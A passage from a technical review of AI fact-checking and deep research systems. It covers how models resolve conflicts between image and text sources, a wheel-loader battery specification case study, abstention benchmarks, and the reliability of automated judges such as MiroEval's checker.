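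In a separate run, naming the faulty item without saying that it was wrong raised the success rate from 4.3% to 20.4%. A general instruction to look for contradictions did not help. Having the model choose which items to check did not help either, since its list of three included the faulty one in only 34% of runs. A checker that works through atomic claims and looks up evidence for each has an advantage over a reviewer with no target. It may still miss a conflict, because about four in five reviews did so even when the prompt named the faulty item.

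### Consequences for checkers

The best evidence on legibility and order comes from open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and most of the conflicts are artificial. Stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, can also switch between following the image and following the text. None of the experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer such errors on clean images. A preference that depends on legibility is also partly sensible, since a blurred number is weaker evidence of what a document contains.

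A model's preference for one source over another is a poor basis for a verdict, because it can depend on factors unrelated to which source is authoritative. If a checker gives a model a compressed screenshot of an annual report and a clean web article with a misprint, the article has an advantage because it is easier to read. If the checker's software puts the article last, that may increase the advantage.

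One way to reduce the problem is to extract the figure from each source in a separate model call, record where it came from, and compare the two with ordinary code. Models usually did well with one source at a time. In Li and colleagues' experiment on order, accuracy with only the image was 90% to 99%. The comparison would reveal a mismatch even if the model, given both sources together, would have picked one without mentioning the conflict. Rules for handling the mismatch could then depend on who published each source instead of how clear it looked.

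*MiroEval* already does something similar, perhaps by accident, because its agent gets only a written answer about an image and so compares text with text. But a misread digit then reaches the agent labelled as tool output, the label that misled decision models most often.

The order of evidence is more likely to affect systems that collect it all before one final model call. CLAIR-Fin, for example, gives its drafting model the most authoritative evidence first, which could work against the ranking if the model gives later evidence more weight. But CLAIR-Fin's evidence is mostly text, and Li and colleagues found that order had inconsistent effects when two texts conflicted, so finding out whether this happens in CLAIR-Fin requires testing it.

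Li and colleagues suggest swapping the order of the sources and asking again, which needs no access to the model's internals. If the answer changes, the first answer depended on the order, and the checker should look at each source separately before giving a verdict. An unchanged answer does not rule out bias. LLaVA-v1.6-34B followed the text heavily in both orders, so the swap would not have revealed its bias.

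## What should a system report when credible sources disagree?

Extracting each figure separately and comparing them in code will reveal a disagreement, but the checker still has to decide what to tell the user. In the wheel-loader case from *MiroEval*, a report stated that the LiuGong 856HE has a 350 kWh, 580 V lithium iron phosphate battery from CATL that charges in under 75 minutes. The technical review the user attached gives the same three figures, but LiuGong's North American product page gives a capacity of 432 kWh. The checker answered CONFLICT, and the human annotator and the final review agreed.

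The two figures differ by 82 kWh. *MiroEval* describes this gap as 23%, which is relative to the review's figure of 350 kWh. Relative to LiuGong's figure of 432 kWh, it is 19%. A checker that ignored gaps of up to 20% would flag this one only if it divided by the review's figure, so it should give the gap in kWh and say which figure any percentage is relative to.

One verdict for the whole statement is also too coarse. The evidence the checker quoted from LiuGong's page includes the capacity but not the voltage or charging time, so on that evidence only the capacity was in dispute. With separate verdicts, the capacity would have been CONFLICT and the other two figures RIGHT, with a note that those two rest on the review alone.

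The checker guessed that the sources might describe different variants of the machine or an updated specification. The final review called this the likely explanation, but neither cited any evidence for it.

### What a wider search finds

More sources make the guess more plausible but also reveal a second disagreement. LiuGong's specification sheet *856HE* (2025) gives a third capacity, 423 kWh. A dealer's listing, *2025 LiuGong Medium Wheel Loaders 856H-E MAX*, gives 432 kWh for the version sold in North America. In the trade press, Power Progress' *LiuGong launches electric wheeled loader* reports 423 kWh for the European launch, EV Engineering & Infrastructure reports 432 kWh for the North American machine, and Construction Equipment Guide has published both figures.

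| Source | Capacity | Voltage | Charging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached review | 350 kWh | 580 V | Under 75 minutes |
| LiuGong's North American page | 432 kWh | – | – |
| Dealer's listing | 432 kWh | 618 V | 90 minutes at 300 kW |
| EV Engineering & Infrastructure | 432 kWh | – | 90 minutes |
| Construction Equipment Guide, one article | 432 kWh | – | 90 minutes |
| LiuGong's specification sheet | 423 kWh | 618 V | Up to 80 minutes at 300 kW |
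| Power Progress | 423 kWh | – | 45 minutes, from 25% to 90% |
| Construction Equipment Guide, another article | 423 kWh | – | Under 2 hours, from 20% to 100% |

The different voltages, 580 V and 618 V, suggest that the review describes a different battery, because nominal voltage depends on how many cells are in series. A misprint seems less likely, since it would have had to change both the capacity and the voltage. The review may cover an earlier model or one for another market. Its date or the full model code would help settle which.

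That doesn't explain the difference between 423 and 432 kWh. Both figures appear with 618 V and for machines of about 21 tonnes, so someone may have swapped two digits. This is an inference, and LiuGong warns on its sheet that equipment can vary by region. The battery's charge capacity would test whether the digits were swapped, because at 618 V, 423 kWh is 684 ampere-hours and 432 kWh is 699.

The charging times may not conflict. Even with no losses, a 300 kW charger needs 423 ÷ 300 = 1.41 hours, or 85 minutes, to fill a 423 kWh battery. The 80 minutes on LiuGong's sheet must therefore refer to a partial charge, while the dealer's 90 minutes could refer to a full charge.

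### Why sources disagree

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that the right response to a conflict depends on its cause. Some of the examples below come from their work.

| Cause | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Different product variant | 350 kWh at 580 V, 432 kWh at 618 V | Several specifications differ together; different model codes or regions |
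| Different version of a document | A company restates last year's revenue | Same publisher, with a later document that explains the change |
| Different date | 258 people had visited the International Space Station by May 2022, 279 by March 2024 | An "as of" date beside each figure |
| Different definition | Full or partial charge; first copies or separate publication of *Star Raiders* | The full text describes different events or conditions |
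| Error in one source | Possibly 423 and 432 kWh | One figure clashes with others in the same source, or with the document it came from |
| Real dispute | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Same question and definitions, but different studies or methods |

A checker should conclude that a dispute is real only after ruling out other explanations, which often means reading beyond the search results. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history, such as the release of its first cars.

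Some conflicts don't affect the verdict. "The battery holds more than 300 kWh" is RIGHT according to every source in the wheel-loader table.

### Choosing a response

When sources disagree, *MiroEval*'s checker labels the claim CONFLICT but doesn't determine which source is correct, a limitation MiroMind acknowledges and leaves to future work. Flagging the conflict avoids endorsing the wrong source and leaves the choice to a person, but gives that person little help. Because only claims labeled RIGHT count toward the score, a report that repeats the 350 kWh from the user's own attachment gets no more credit for that figure than a report that invents a capacity.

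Following the primary source is easy to explain to a user and works well when the publisher determines the figure, as with the revenue a company reported. In the loader case, it would rule out the review's 350 kWh if all the sources described the same machine, but it wouldn't help a system choose between 423 and 432, since LiuGong has published both.

For quantities that change over time, such as the number of visitors to the space station, the later figure is usually better. A page published this year can repeat a number from three years ago, so the system should compare the dates of the figures rather than the dates of the pages. However, the latest specification could mislead someone who owns an older machine.

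Another option is to weight sources by authority, as CLAIR-Fin does with tables, prose and charts. Fixed weights make the choice predictable, but they produce a single answer even when two sources are nearly equal, and the user may never learn about the other source. Instructing a model to follow the more authoritative source may not work. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found it far easier to strengthen a model's existing preference for a source than to make it follow the opposite one, as reported in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*.

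The best default is probably to report both figures with the likely reason they differ, since this preserves the most information. For the loader, a checker could report that the review gives 350 kWh at 580 V, that LiuGong's documents give 423 or 432 kWh, and that the review probably describes a different battery. Attributing each figure to its source lets the checker confirm what it reports, because "the review gives 350 kWh" is true whichever capacity is correct.

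A system can make an error look like a legitimate alternative. One source in Cattan and colleagues' data wrongly gives 30 May 2017, the day the fifth season of *Prison Break* ended, as its release date. One model answered that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May, which kept the error by treating the premiere and the release as separate events.

Sometimes the system can settle a conflict by asking the user. The owner of a loader, for example, can read the model code off the machine, which may be quicker than searching. But questions take up the user's time and can't resolve a real dispute among experts. They also don't work when a system is checking dozens of claims in a finished report and nobody is there to answer.

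If a wrong figure would have serious consequences and no source is clearly better, the checker can abstain. Someone choosing a charger for a fleet of loaders would be better off with no battery capacity figure than with the wrong one. But abstaining without an explanation discards useful information, in this case that every source gives at least 350 kWh.

### Why the majority can be wrong

Taking the majority works when sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose there are two candidate figures and each source has an 80% chance of giving the right one. The majority of three independent sources is right with probability

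0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%

If two more pages copy the first source, its answer gets three of the five votes and always wins, so the majority is right only 80% of the time. Grouping the copies with the original and giving each group one vote brings the majority's accuracy back to 90%.

In the wheel-loader table, four rows list 432 kWh, three list 423 and one lists 350. EV Engineering & Infrastructure and Construction Equipment Guide describe the 432 kWh battery in almost identical sentences, followed by the same working times of 10 hours for light jobs and 8 for heavy ones, so both articles probably draw on one press release. LiuGong probably supplied every 423 and 432 in the table, so the count mostly measures how often others have reprinted its material.

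Language models can favour the more common answer without being told to. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset for testing how models handle mixed search results. It has 500 ambiguous questions, many with several right answers, and an average of 5.5 documents per question. For example, Michael Jordan's birth year is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. Some documents contain a planted false answer, and others are irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

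Llama 3.3 70B got the best result, 34.4%, using a method in which a separate copy of the model reads each document. The copies debate for up to three rounds, and another model call combines their answers. The same model scored 32.6% when given all the documents in one prompt. The method helped Qwen2.5-72B more, raising its score from 20.6% to 26.4%. These models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform, but two further experiments show what makes the task hard.

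The first experiment used 200 questions with two valid answers. The researchers kept one document supporting one answer and increased the number supporting the other from one to three. Although every document was accurate, the single-prompt method did worse as the imbalance grew, by up to 8%, because it tended to leave out the answer with less support. The second experiment added one to three documents that repeated the same false answer, and performance fell by 46%. The debate method handled the imbalance better, but it also did worse as the number of false documents increased.

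### When the maker's page should not win

A manufacturer is normally the best source for the rated capacity of a machine it sells, but a weaker source for performance, because it benefits from a good result. According to Power Progress, LiuGong said that a fast charge takes its loader's 423 kWh battery from 25% to 90% in 45 minutes. That means adding 275 kWh at an average of 367 kW, yet the most powerful charger LiuGong recommends on its 2025 sheet supplies 300 kW. Construction Equipment Guide also reports LiuGong's claim that the loader's lifetime operating costs are 40% lower than a diesel machine's. An independent test would be better evidence on both points.

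A system also shouldn't automatically prefer the maker's page if that page covers a different model from the one in the claim, or if it conflicts with the maker's own technical documents. A maker may prepare its specification sheets more carefully than its marketing pages. For the loader, a photograph of the battery's rating plate would be stronger evidence than either.

### Can models identify the cause?

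Cattan and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested this with a benchmark called CONFLICTS. It has 458 queries with an average of 9.2 web search results each. Two annotators labelled the relationship between the sources for each query, resolved their differences by discussion, and passed the result to a third for review. For each label the researchers defined how a model should respond:

- No conflict: answer plainly, without hedging.
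- Complementary information: combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate.
- Conflicting opinions or research: summarise the different views neutrally.
- Outdated information: give the most recent answer.
- Misinformation: disregard the inaccurate source.

The five models that had to name the type of conflict got it right for 53.1% to 65.3% of the queries. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35.2%. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each response followed the expected behaviour, and its judgements matched human ratings on 89% of a sample of 100. The table shows the percentage of responses judged suitable when the same model answered with its reasoning mode on, so it was grading its own answers.

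| Type | Queries | Ordinary prompt | Model names the type first | Prompt gives the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 115 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions | 115 | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

With an ordinary prompt, the model often gave only one side of a dispute or clearly favoured one. Asking it to name the type of conflict before answering doubled its score on disputed questions, which accounted for almost all of the overall improvement. But it did slightly worse when there was no conflict, probably because looking for conflicts led it to hedge plain answers. This matters for a checker because most claims are not in dispute.

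Identifying the type of conflict helped models least with outdated information and misinformation, the types closest to a disagreement about a figure. Once a conflict is identified as outdated information, the model still has to work out which source is out of date. On queries with a single correct answer, responses to ordinary prompts included that answer 87% to 92% of the time, but a response could still fail by presenting an old figure as a rival view.

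Only five of the 458 queries involved misinformation. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most unreliable pages out of the top results. But they selected the queries from datasets prone to conflict, so the proportions don't show how often each type of conflict occurs on the web.

### Contradictions in research reports

*MiroEval* also grades how well deep research systems handle contradictions in the evidence they collect. GPT-5.2 scores each system on whether it notices and resolves them, rather than ignoring them or passing them on to the reader. On the 30 tasks with attachments, scores ranged from 56.3 for Qwen-3.5-Plus to 86.9 for MiroThinker-H1, which is made by MiroMind, the company that also produced the benchmark. Seven of the ten systems scored between 70.7 and 76.0, which is too close to rank them on so few tasks.

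These scores are not percentages of conflicts resolved correctly. MiroMind doesn't describe an answer key for the conflicts, so a system could probably score well after choosing the wrong source if it gave a plausible reason. Some of the conflicts are also artificial, because one method for writing hard tasks is to plant a contradiction between the question and the attachment, such as a different number or date, for the system to find.

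AVerImaTeC's verdict "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking" offers only weak evidence on this question. Ullrich and Drchal had GPT-5.1 rate from 1 to 5 how well each of the four verdicts fitted a claim before choosing one. They note that 95% of the training claims are refuted. Most test claims are too, and by a rough count only about 30 are labelled either "conflicting" or "not enough evidence", so a system that never used the conflict label would score almost as well. The label also covers cherry-picking, so a correct answer doesn't show that the system found two sources that disagree.

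### Testing abstention

Other benchmarks count flagging a conflict or abstaining as a separate outcome. *CLASH* (2025) pairs photographs with captions that contradict them, and a grading model labels each answer IMAGE, TEXT, CONFLICT or NONE. The answer "Conflicting information" earns the CONFLICT label even though it gives neither value. A checker that responded this way about the wheel loader would leave the user to find both capacities.

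*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) has 4,080 multiple-choice questions, each with an option to abstain. Its developers started with sets of material that each covered one subject in three forms, including text and audio, then replaced one or more forms with material about something else. These conflicts are clear by design, so they are probably much easier to notice than the difference between 423 and 432.

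CMC-Bench, which Catapang introduced in 2026, is closer to what a checker faces. *CARGO-VL* (2026) describes four conditions in the benchmark: the image and text agree, only the image is right, only the text is right, or both are wrong. In one example, the image supports 2019 and the retrieved text gives 2020. A model can't do well across all four conditions by always relying on the same source or always abstaining. *CARGO-VL* proposes a training method meant to keep models abstaining when they should without declining questions they could answer.

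*CAER* (2026) reports that models faced with a conflict tend either to accept the misleading text or to refuse unnecessarily. One model, InternVL3-8B, answered 69.7% of ordinary questions about images correctly, but false premises in the wording caused failures at a rate of 52.3%.

A checker should also record why it abstained. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) treats insufficient evidence and the model's uncertainty as separate reasons. This helps because a checker with insufficient evidence needs to search again, while an uncertain model may only need to reread the same page.

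The reference answers in such benchmarks can also be doubtful. *ConflictScore* (2026) introduced a dataset that combines existing datasets and keeps their labels. One of its claims is that cats can truly understand human emotions. The passage paired with this claim concludes that there is no scientific evidence that cats can read our thoughts or emotions, yet the reference label is "Support". The automatic scorer answered "Contradict", which was counted as an error.

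## How reliable are complete systems, and the checkers that grade them?

A deep research system that works from a user's file has to read the figures, find sources, compare them, handle conflicts and write the report in one run. An error at any step can end up in the report. *MiroEval* grades such reports with the checker described earlier. Its factuality score is the share of statements marked RIGHT, averaged over tasks. It also gives one score for the writing and analysis and another for the research process, then averages all three scores into an overall score out of 100.

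MiroMind collected the reports in March 2026, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones it tested. The table shows the results on the 30 tasks with attachments. The last two columns give the share of each system's statements that the checker marked WRONG or UNKNOWN.

| System | Overall | Factuality | WRONG | UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 74.5 | 78.5 | 4.8% | 14.1% |
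| MiroThinker-1.7 | 71.6 | 78.4 | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 70.2 | 77.0 | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro Deep Research | 68.1 | 73.7 | 7.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 Research | 66.4 | 70.7 | 6.3% | 18.2% |
| ChatGLM Agent | 63.6 | 71.6 | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 Research | 63.3 | 71.0 | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Manus-1.6-Max Wide Research | 62.0 | 70.0 | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| Grok Deep Research | 60.5 | 71.5 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
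| Qwen-3.5-Plus Deep Research | 56.1 | 69.9 | 12.5% | 12.7% |

The reports contain about 47 statements each. The checker marked 8.1% of all statements WRONG and 14.5% UNKNOWN, or about four WRONG and seven UNKNOWN per report. Even MiroThinker-H1, which had the lowest share of errors, averaged nearly three WRONG statements per report.

UNKNOWN lowers the factuality score as much as WRONG does, so a low score can come from either false statements or unconfirmed ones. Claude-Opus-4.6 came eighth of ten on factuality, yet only the two MiroThinker models had a smaller share of WRONG statements. Its score is low because the checker could not confirm 18.2% of its statements. Some of those may be true but obscure, and a reader who cares mainly about avoiding false figures might well prefer Claude-Opus-4.6 to systems that scored higher.

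### Do attachments make reports worse?

*MiroEval* states that most systems score 3 to 10 points lower overall on tasks with attachments than on the 70 text-only tasks. Its table shows a drop of at least 3 points for only five of the ten systems. The largest drop is 8.6 points, and Grok's score rose slightly. The paper also describes factuality as stable because it fell by only 0.2 points on average, but the changes for individual systems range from −6.3 to +7.8.

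The two sets of tasks also differ in more than the attachments. MiroMind wrote all 30 attachment tasks by adapting patterns from real users' requests. It produced half of the text-only tasks that way and had software generate the other half from recent news, and those turned out to be easier. Comparing the attachment tasks with only the 35 user-derived text tasks is fairer, and it gives a different result:

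| System | Overall, against all 70 | Overall, against the 35 | Factuality, against all 70 | Factuality, against the 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | −3.0 | −1.5 | −2.6 | +0.1 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | −3.9 | −2.8 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | −6.5 | −4.0 | −6.3 | −3.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −1.8 | −0.4 | +2.4 | +4.2 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | −1.3 | −1.0 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| ChatGLM Agent | −2.2 | +0.7 | +3.0 | +8.7 |
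| MiniMax-M2.5 | −4.1 | −2.2 | −0.8 | +3.5 |
| Manus-1.6-Max | −2.0 | −1.2 | −2.6 | +2.1 |
| Grok | +0.3 | −2.4 | +7.8 | +5.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | −8.6 | −6.2 | −3.2 | −0.4 |
| Average | −3.3 | −2.1 | −0.2 | +2.1 |

In this comparison, only two systems lose 3 points or more with attachments, and average factuality is 2.1 points higher. One possible reason is that a report can repeat figures from the user's own file, and the checker then finds them there and marks them RIGHT. If so, part of the factuality score on these tasks measures copying. The gain may also be noise, because the topics still differ between the two sets and a system's score can move by about three points from one run to the next. The table does rule out a large general loss of accuracy.

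### Conclusions that the research doesn't support

*MiroEval* also compares each report with the system's trace, which is the record of its searches, the pages it read and its intermediate notes. GPT-5.2 extracts the main findings from both and scores the match in each direction. On the attachment tasks, systems scored 61.7 to 86.6 on whether the report included the findings in the trace, but only 39.3 to 63.4 on whether the trace supported the report's conclusions. Every system scored lower on the second measure, by 20 to 31 points.

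These scores are a judge's grades, not percentages of conclusions, and they don't show that the unsupported conclusions are false. A model may have recalled a correct figure from its training, invented one, or taken a step that its log left out. The method depends on how much of a product's working the company reveals, so a product that shows only a summary of its trace could look worse than it is. But a report with a missing trace takes more work to check. When a figure leads back to a page the system opened, the checker can open the same page instead of starting the search again.

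MiroThinker-H1 stayed within its evidence on a task that asked which companies had hired the most graduates of China's elite "985" universities. Public data were incomplete, and many universities' lists mixed companies with government bodies. The system excluded the government bodies at the start, listed candidates and added that the data couldn't support a reliable top ten. Two other MiroThinker versions drew conclusions that went beyond their evidence, although one of them had gathered more evidence from individual universities.

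### Checking citations and images

*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and agents on 140 tasks that each combine a question with one or more images. Forty tasks use everyday images such as screenshots, and the other hundred use charts, tables and diagrams that need closer analysis. Each report is scored out of 100, and writing quality makes up only a fifth of the score.

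Half of the score is for evidence. The software pairs each cited claim with its web address and fetches the page, and a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether the page supports the claim. This half also covers how well the report used the images in the task. Each task comes with notes, written by its author, on the important facts visible in the images, such as numbers, labels and names. The judge compares the report with these notes and gives a grade from 0 to 10, where 6 or more is a pass. The judge doesn't see the images, so the check depends on how accurate and complete the notes are.

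The remaining 30% is for a report's own images and whether they match the text around them. The table shows six of the 28 systems.

| System | Could see the images | Had web search | Overall | Image check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | 50.6 | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | No | 43.7 | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | No | 40.8 | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3 235B | No | No | 36.0 | 17.1% |
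| Qwen 3 VL 235B | Yes | No | 35.1 | 43.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Yes | Yes | 33.8 | 35.0% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate on the image check but failed nearly half the time. Models that couldn't see the images passed 14% to 19% of the tasks, so either the wording of some questions reveals the relevant facts or the judge is lenient.

The overall score doesn't reliably show whether a system can use images as evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had neither images nor web search, ranked sixth of 28 systems. Google made the five systems above it and also the judge. Bias toward Google's systems can't fully explain their lead, because when Huang and colleagues gave 120 of the reports to judges from three companies, all three ranked the same system first.

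The two Qwen models, only one of which accepts images, show the main kinds of failure. The one that accepts images passed the image check far more often, but it also made more mistakes in reading details such as numerals, dates, labels and table cells. This is partly expected, since a model that can't see a table can't misread its cells. For numerical claims, though, the image model's readings need a second check, because its errors look like real data.

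The other common failure was getting the entity wrong. For example, a report can cite a real page for revenue but attach the figure to the wrong company, and checking that the page exists would not catch this. Google's Gemini Deep Research, an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro, cited sources for more of its claims than the plain model did, but its reports also had more of these errors.

Finding the evidence may be as hard as using it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that chatbots relying on memory had macro F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average but sometimes lowered the score. Web search helped more, though not consistently. As the title suggests, evidence selected in advance also helped. This fits the result on AVerImaTeC, where the same model went from 17% when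 it searched for its own evidence to 82% when it received the annotators' evidence.

### Systems that check their own work

Some newer systems check evidence while they are writing, before an outside grader sees the report. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PTAH, which has separate agents for planning, research and writing. A verifier agent must approve the plan before research begins, and each section's evidence before the writer can use it. Fixed rules check the format, and a language model checks whether the evidence supports the claims, the numbers match their references and the images suit the section. Work that fails goes back for revision.

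The verifier is Qwen3-32B, the same model that plans and does the research. If it tends to confuse operating profit with net profit, the verifier will probably approve the mistake. Qwen3-32B also accepts only text, so it presumably judges images from the surrounding text.

PTAH scored 45.16 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 45.00 for WebThinker, a simpler system that writes text-only reports. On DeepConsult, a set of consulting questions, PTAH scored 16.18 and WebThinker scored 7.35. These benchmarks grade qualities such as insight, completeness and readability, so the scores don't show how many false claims the verifier stopped.

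*ViDR* (Shi, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to include original charts from its sources in the reports it writes. Many systems redraw a chart from extracted numbers, which loses the labels and context that a reader needs to check it. ViDR filters out logos and advertisements, has a vision model describe each remaining image, and records which claim the image could support. It gives each section only the evidence that belongs to it. It also marks claims with too little support as gaps and tells the writing model to be cautious about them.

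Before publishing, ViDR checks its references to images. Code can reliably catch one common fault, where a model cites an image it was never given, because the software has a list of the images it supplied. Code can't check whether the model read a chart correctly, but a reader can if the original chart is beside the text. Shi and colleagues report that ViDR scored highest overall among the systems they compared on their own benchmark of 160 questions, with its largest gains in the use of source images.

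### Who checks the checker?

*MiroEval* states that human verification confirmed its quality "at 92.0% precision". Three annotators checked a sample of the benchmark's questions and judged 92.0% of them to be genuine research tasks that needed a web search. The figure does not measure whether the benchmark's verdicts are right.

The appendix has more relevant tests, but they mostly concern rankings. The four systems MiroMind retested kept the same overall order over three runs and when the judge's instructions were reworded. Five volunteers also ranked the ten systems on five tasks, and their order was close to the benchmark's. *MiroEval* reports a Kendall's τ of 0.91 between the two orders, where 1 means they are identical, but the published ranks give 0.87. The volunteers ranked whole reports and did not review individual verdicts.

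When MiroMind replaced the checking model, GPT-5-mini, with Gemini 3 Flash on the text-only tasks, the order of the six systems tested did not change. The number of statements that passed changed a great deal:

| System | Factuality, GPT-5-mini | Factuality, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 83.3 | 89.3 |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 81.1 | 88.6 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 79.4 | 87.6 |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 76.2 | 86.2 |
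| Gemini-3.1-Pro Deep Research | 71.3 | 81.8 |
| ChatGLM Agent | 68.6 | 80.3 |

With the second checker, the share of statements not marked RIGHT fell by 36% to 42% for every system. The two checkers must have disagreed on at least 6% to 12% of statements, unless they split the reports into very different ones. The benchmark is therefore fairly good evidence of which systems are more accurate, but weak evidence of how often each one is wrong.

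The paper gives no figure for how often its verdicts match human ones, and this leaves the 8.1% of WRONG statements hard to interpret. Suppose that 4% of all statements are false, that the checker catches 80% of those, and that it also marks 5% of the true statements WRONG. It would then mark

0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.0%

of the statements WRONG, and 60% of those would be true. But if 10% of statements are false and the checker catches 80% of them without ever rejecting a true one, it would also mark 8.0% WRONG, and every one of those verdicts would be correct. The published counts can't distinguish between these two cases.

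The paper gives five worked examples, each with a human label. The checker and the annotator agreed on Huawei's results and the wheel loader. They disagreed on *Star Raiders*, Alphabet's growth in AI revenue and the oil price. The final review sided with the annotator on the first two and with the checker on the third. The paper describes the checker's errors as occasional. MiroMind chose the examples to illustrate particular points, so they don't give an error rate.

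### When the human is wrong

In the oil-price case, the annotator accepted the claim that oil fell below $40 a barrel in the second half of 2014. The checker looked up monthly data from the US Energy Information Administration, where Brent crude was $106.77 in July and $62.34 in December. The American benchmark, West Texas Intermediate, averaged about $59 in December. The annotator probably recognised the familiar and correct explanation for the fall, oversupply and weak demand, and didn't look up the price.

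A test that treated this annotator as the standard would have counted the checker's correct verdict as an error. Even two careful judges who each get 95% of two-way verdicts right will agree on only 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, if their mistakes are independent. To test a checker properly, someone therefore needs to review the disagreements again with sources, as in these five examples but on a random sample.

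The checker's explanation wrongly adds that prices did not fall below $40 until early 2016, and the final review repeats this. Both benchmarks averaged less than $40 in December 2015. A user who copied the explanation into a corrected report would introduce a new error. The final review missed the mistake, as it missed the wrong quotient in the Huawei case, because the verdict was right.

FinCriticalED did test the verdicts of its judge, GPT-4o, and reports 95% strict agreement. This judge has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether a known fact appears correctly in a transcription, with no searching and no conflicting sources. Even so, the benchmark's five best systems scored between 96.7% and 97.3%, a range much smaller than the 5% disagreement, so the judge's mistakes could easily change their order.

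Huang and colleagues tested their automated judge more thoroughly, and some of the results are not reassuring. In 73.5% of comparisons between two reports, it picked the one that most human raters preferred. Individual raters agreed with one another 69.8% of the time, but this doesn't show that the software did better than people, because a majority is easier to agree with than a single person.

The judge was much less consistent when checking whether a report used the task's images correctly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same reports repeatedly, its pass-or-fail decisions matched 73.3% of the time, compared with about 54% if it had passed 35% of the reports at random. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.2 lowered the average score on this check from 38.6 to 26.4 for the same reports. GPT-5.2 also graded writing more strictly and citations more generously. The two judges' average overall scores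 were nearly identical, at 36.8 and 37.1, only because these differences cancelled out.

### A benchmark whose makers come first

MiroMind's own models took the top two places on the tasks with attachments, and MiroThinker-H1 was also first on text-only tasks. Some evidence suggests this isn't favouritism. The judges for the main results are OpenAI models, which would more likely favour OpenAI's product, and the volunteers also ranked MiroThinker-H1 first.

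But the choice of tasks may have helped MiroThinker-H1. *MiroEval* based its user-derived tasks on requests that MiroMind saw while testing its own research system. On the 35 text-only tasks based on those requests, MiroThinker-H1 led OpenAI Deep Research by 76.0 to 74.2. On the 35 text-only tasks that software generated from the news, OpenAI's system led by 79.3 to 79.0. All of the tasks with attachments were based on MiroMind's user requests. A company that has spent months improving its product for its own users can do well on tasks based on their requests, even if it doesn't intend to bias the result. The test would be more convincing if another organisation chose the tasks.

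### Chatbots in public use

Most people who check a claim with AI use an ordinary chatbot or the summary above their search results. In an October 2025 study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 45% of more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of answers contained factual errors. DW, one of the broadcasters, reports that the problems appeared regardless of language or country.

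These rates are per answer, so they aren't comparable with the 8.1% of statements that *MiroEval*'s checker marked WRONG. If errors were independent and occurred at that rate, an answer with three statements would have at least one error about 22% of the time.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots on the kind of material that people try to verify. In August 2026, it reported that several models gave false information about AI-generated images, wars and royal fall-outs, both before and after the charity had written about the claims (Full Fact, 2026). In the later cases the correct answer was already on the web, but the chatbots failed to find or use it.

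The charity has found the same problem with image search. The Independent's *Fact check* reports the charity's finding that AI-written summaries in Google Lens gave false information about images spreading on social media, some of which concerned the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. A reverse image search may well list a page that identifies the picture, but a user who reads only the summary above it won't see that page.

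Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a more systematic test, in which the charity's staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim on the sensitive political topics. The recurring faults were giving outdated numbers as current and giving rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Both matter for figures, because they are errors of period or entity, which the comparison questions described earlier cover. A few chatbots also changed their answers from one day to the next, so a single test would have missed part of the problem.

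NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment run with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Popular chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign governments. The AI summaries in search results did worse, but still rejected the stories more often than not.

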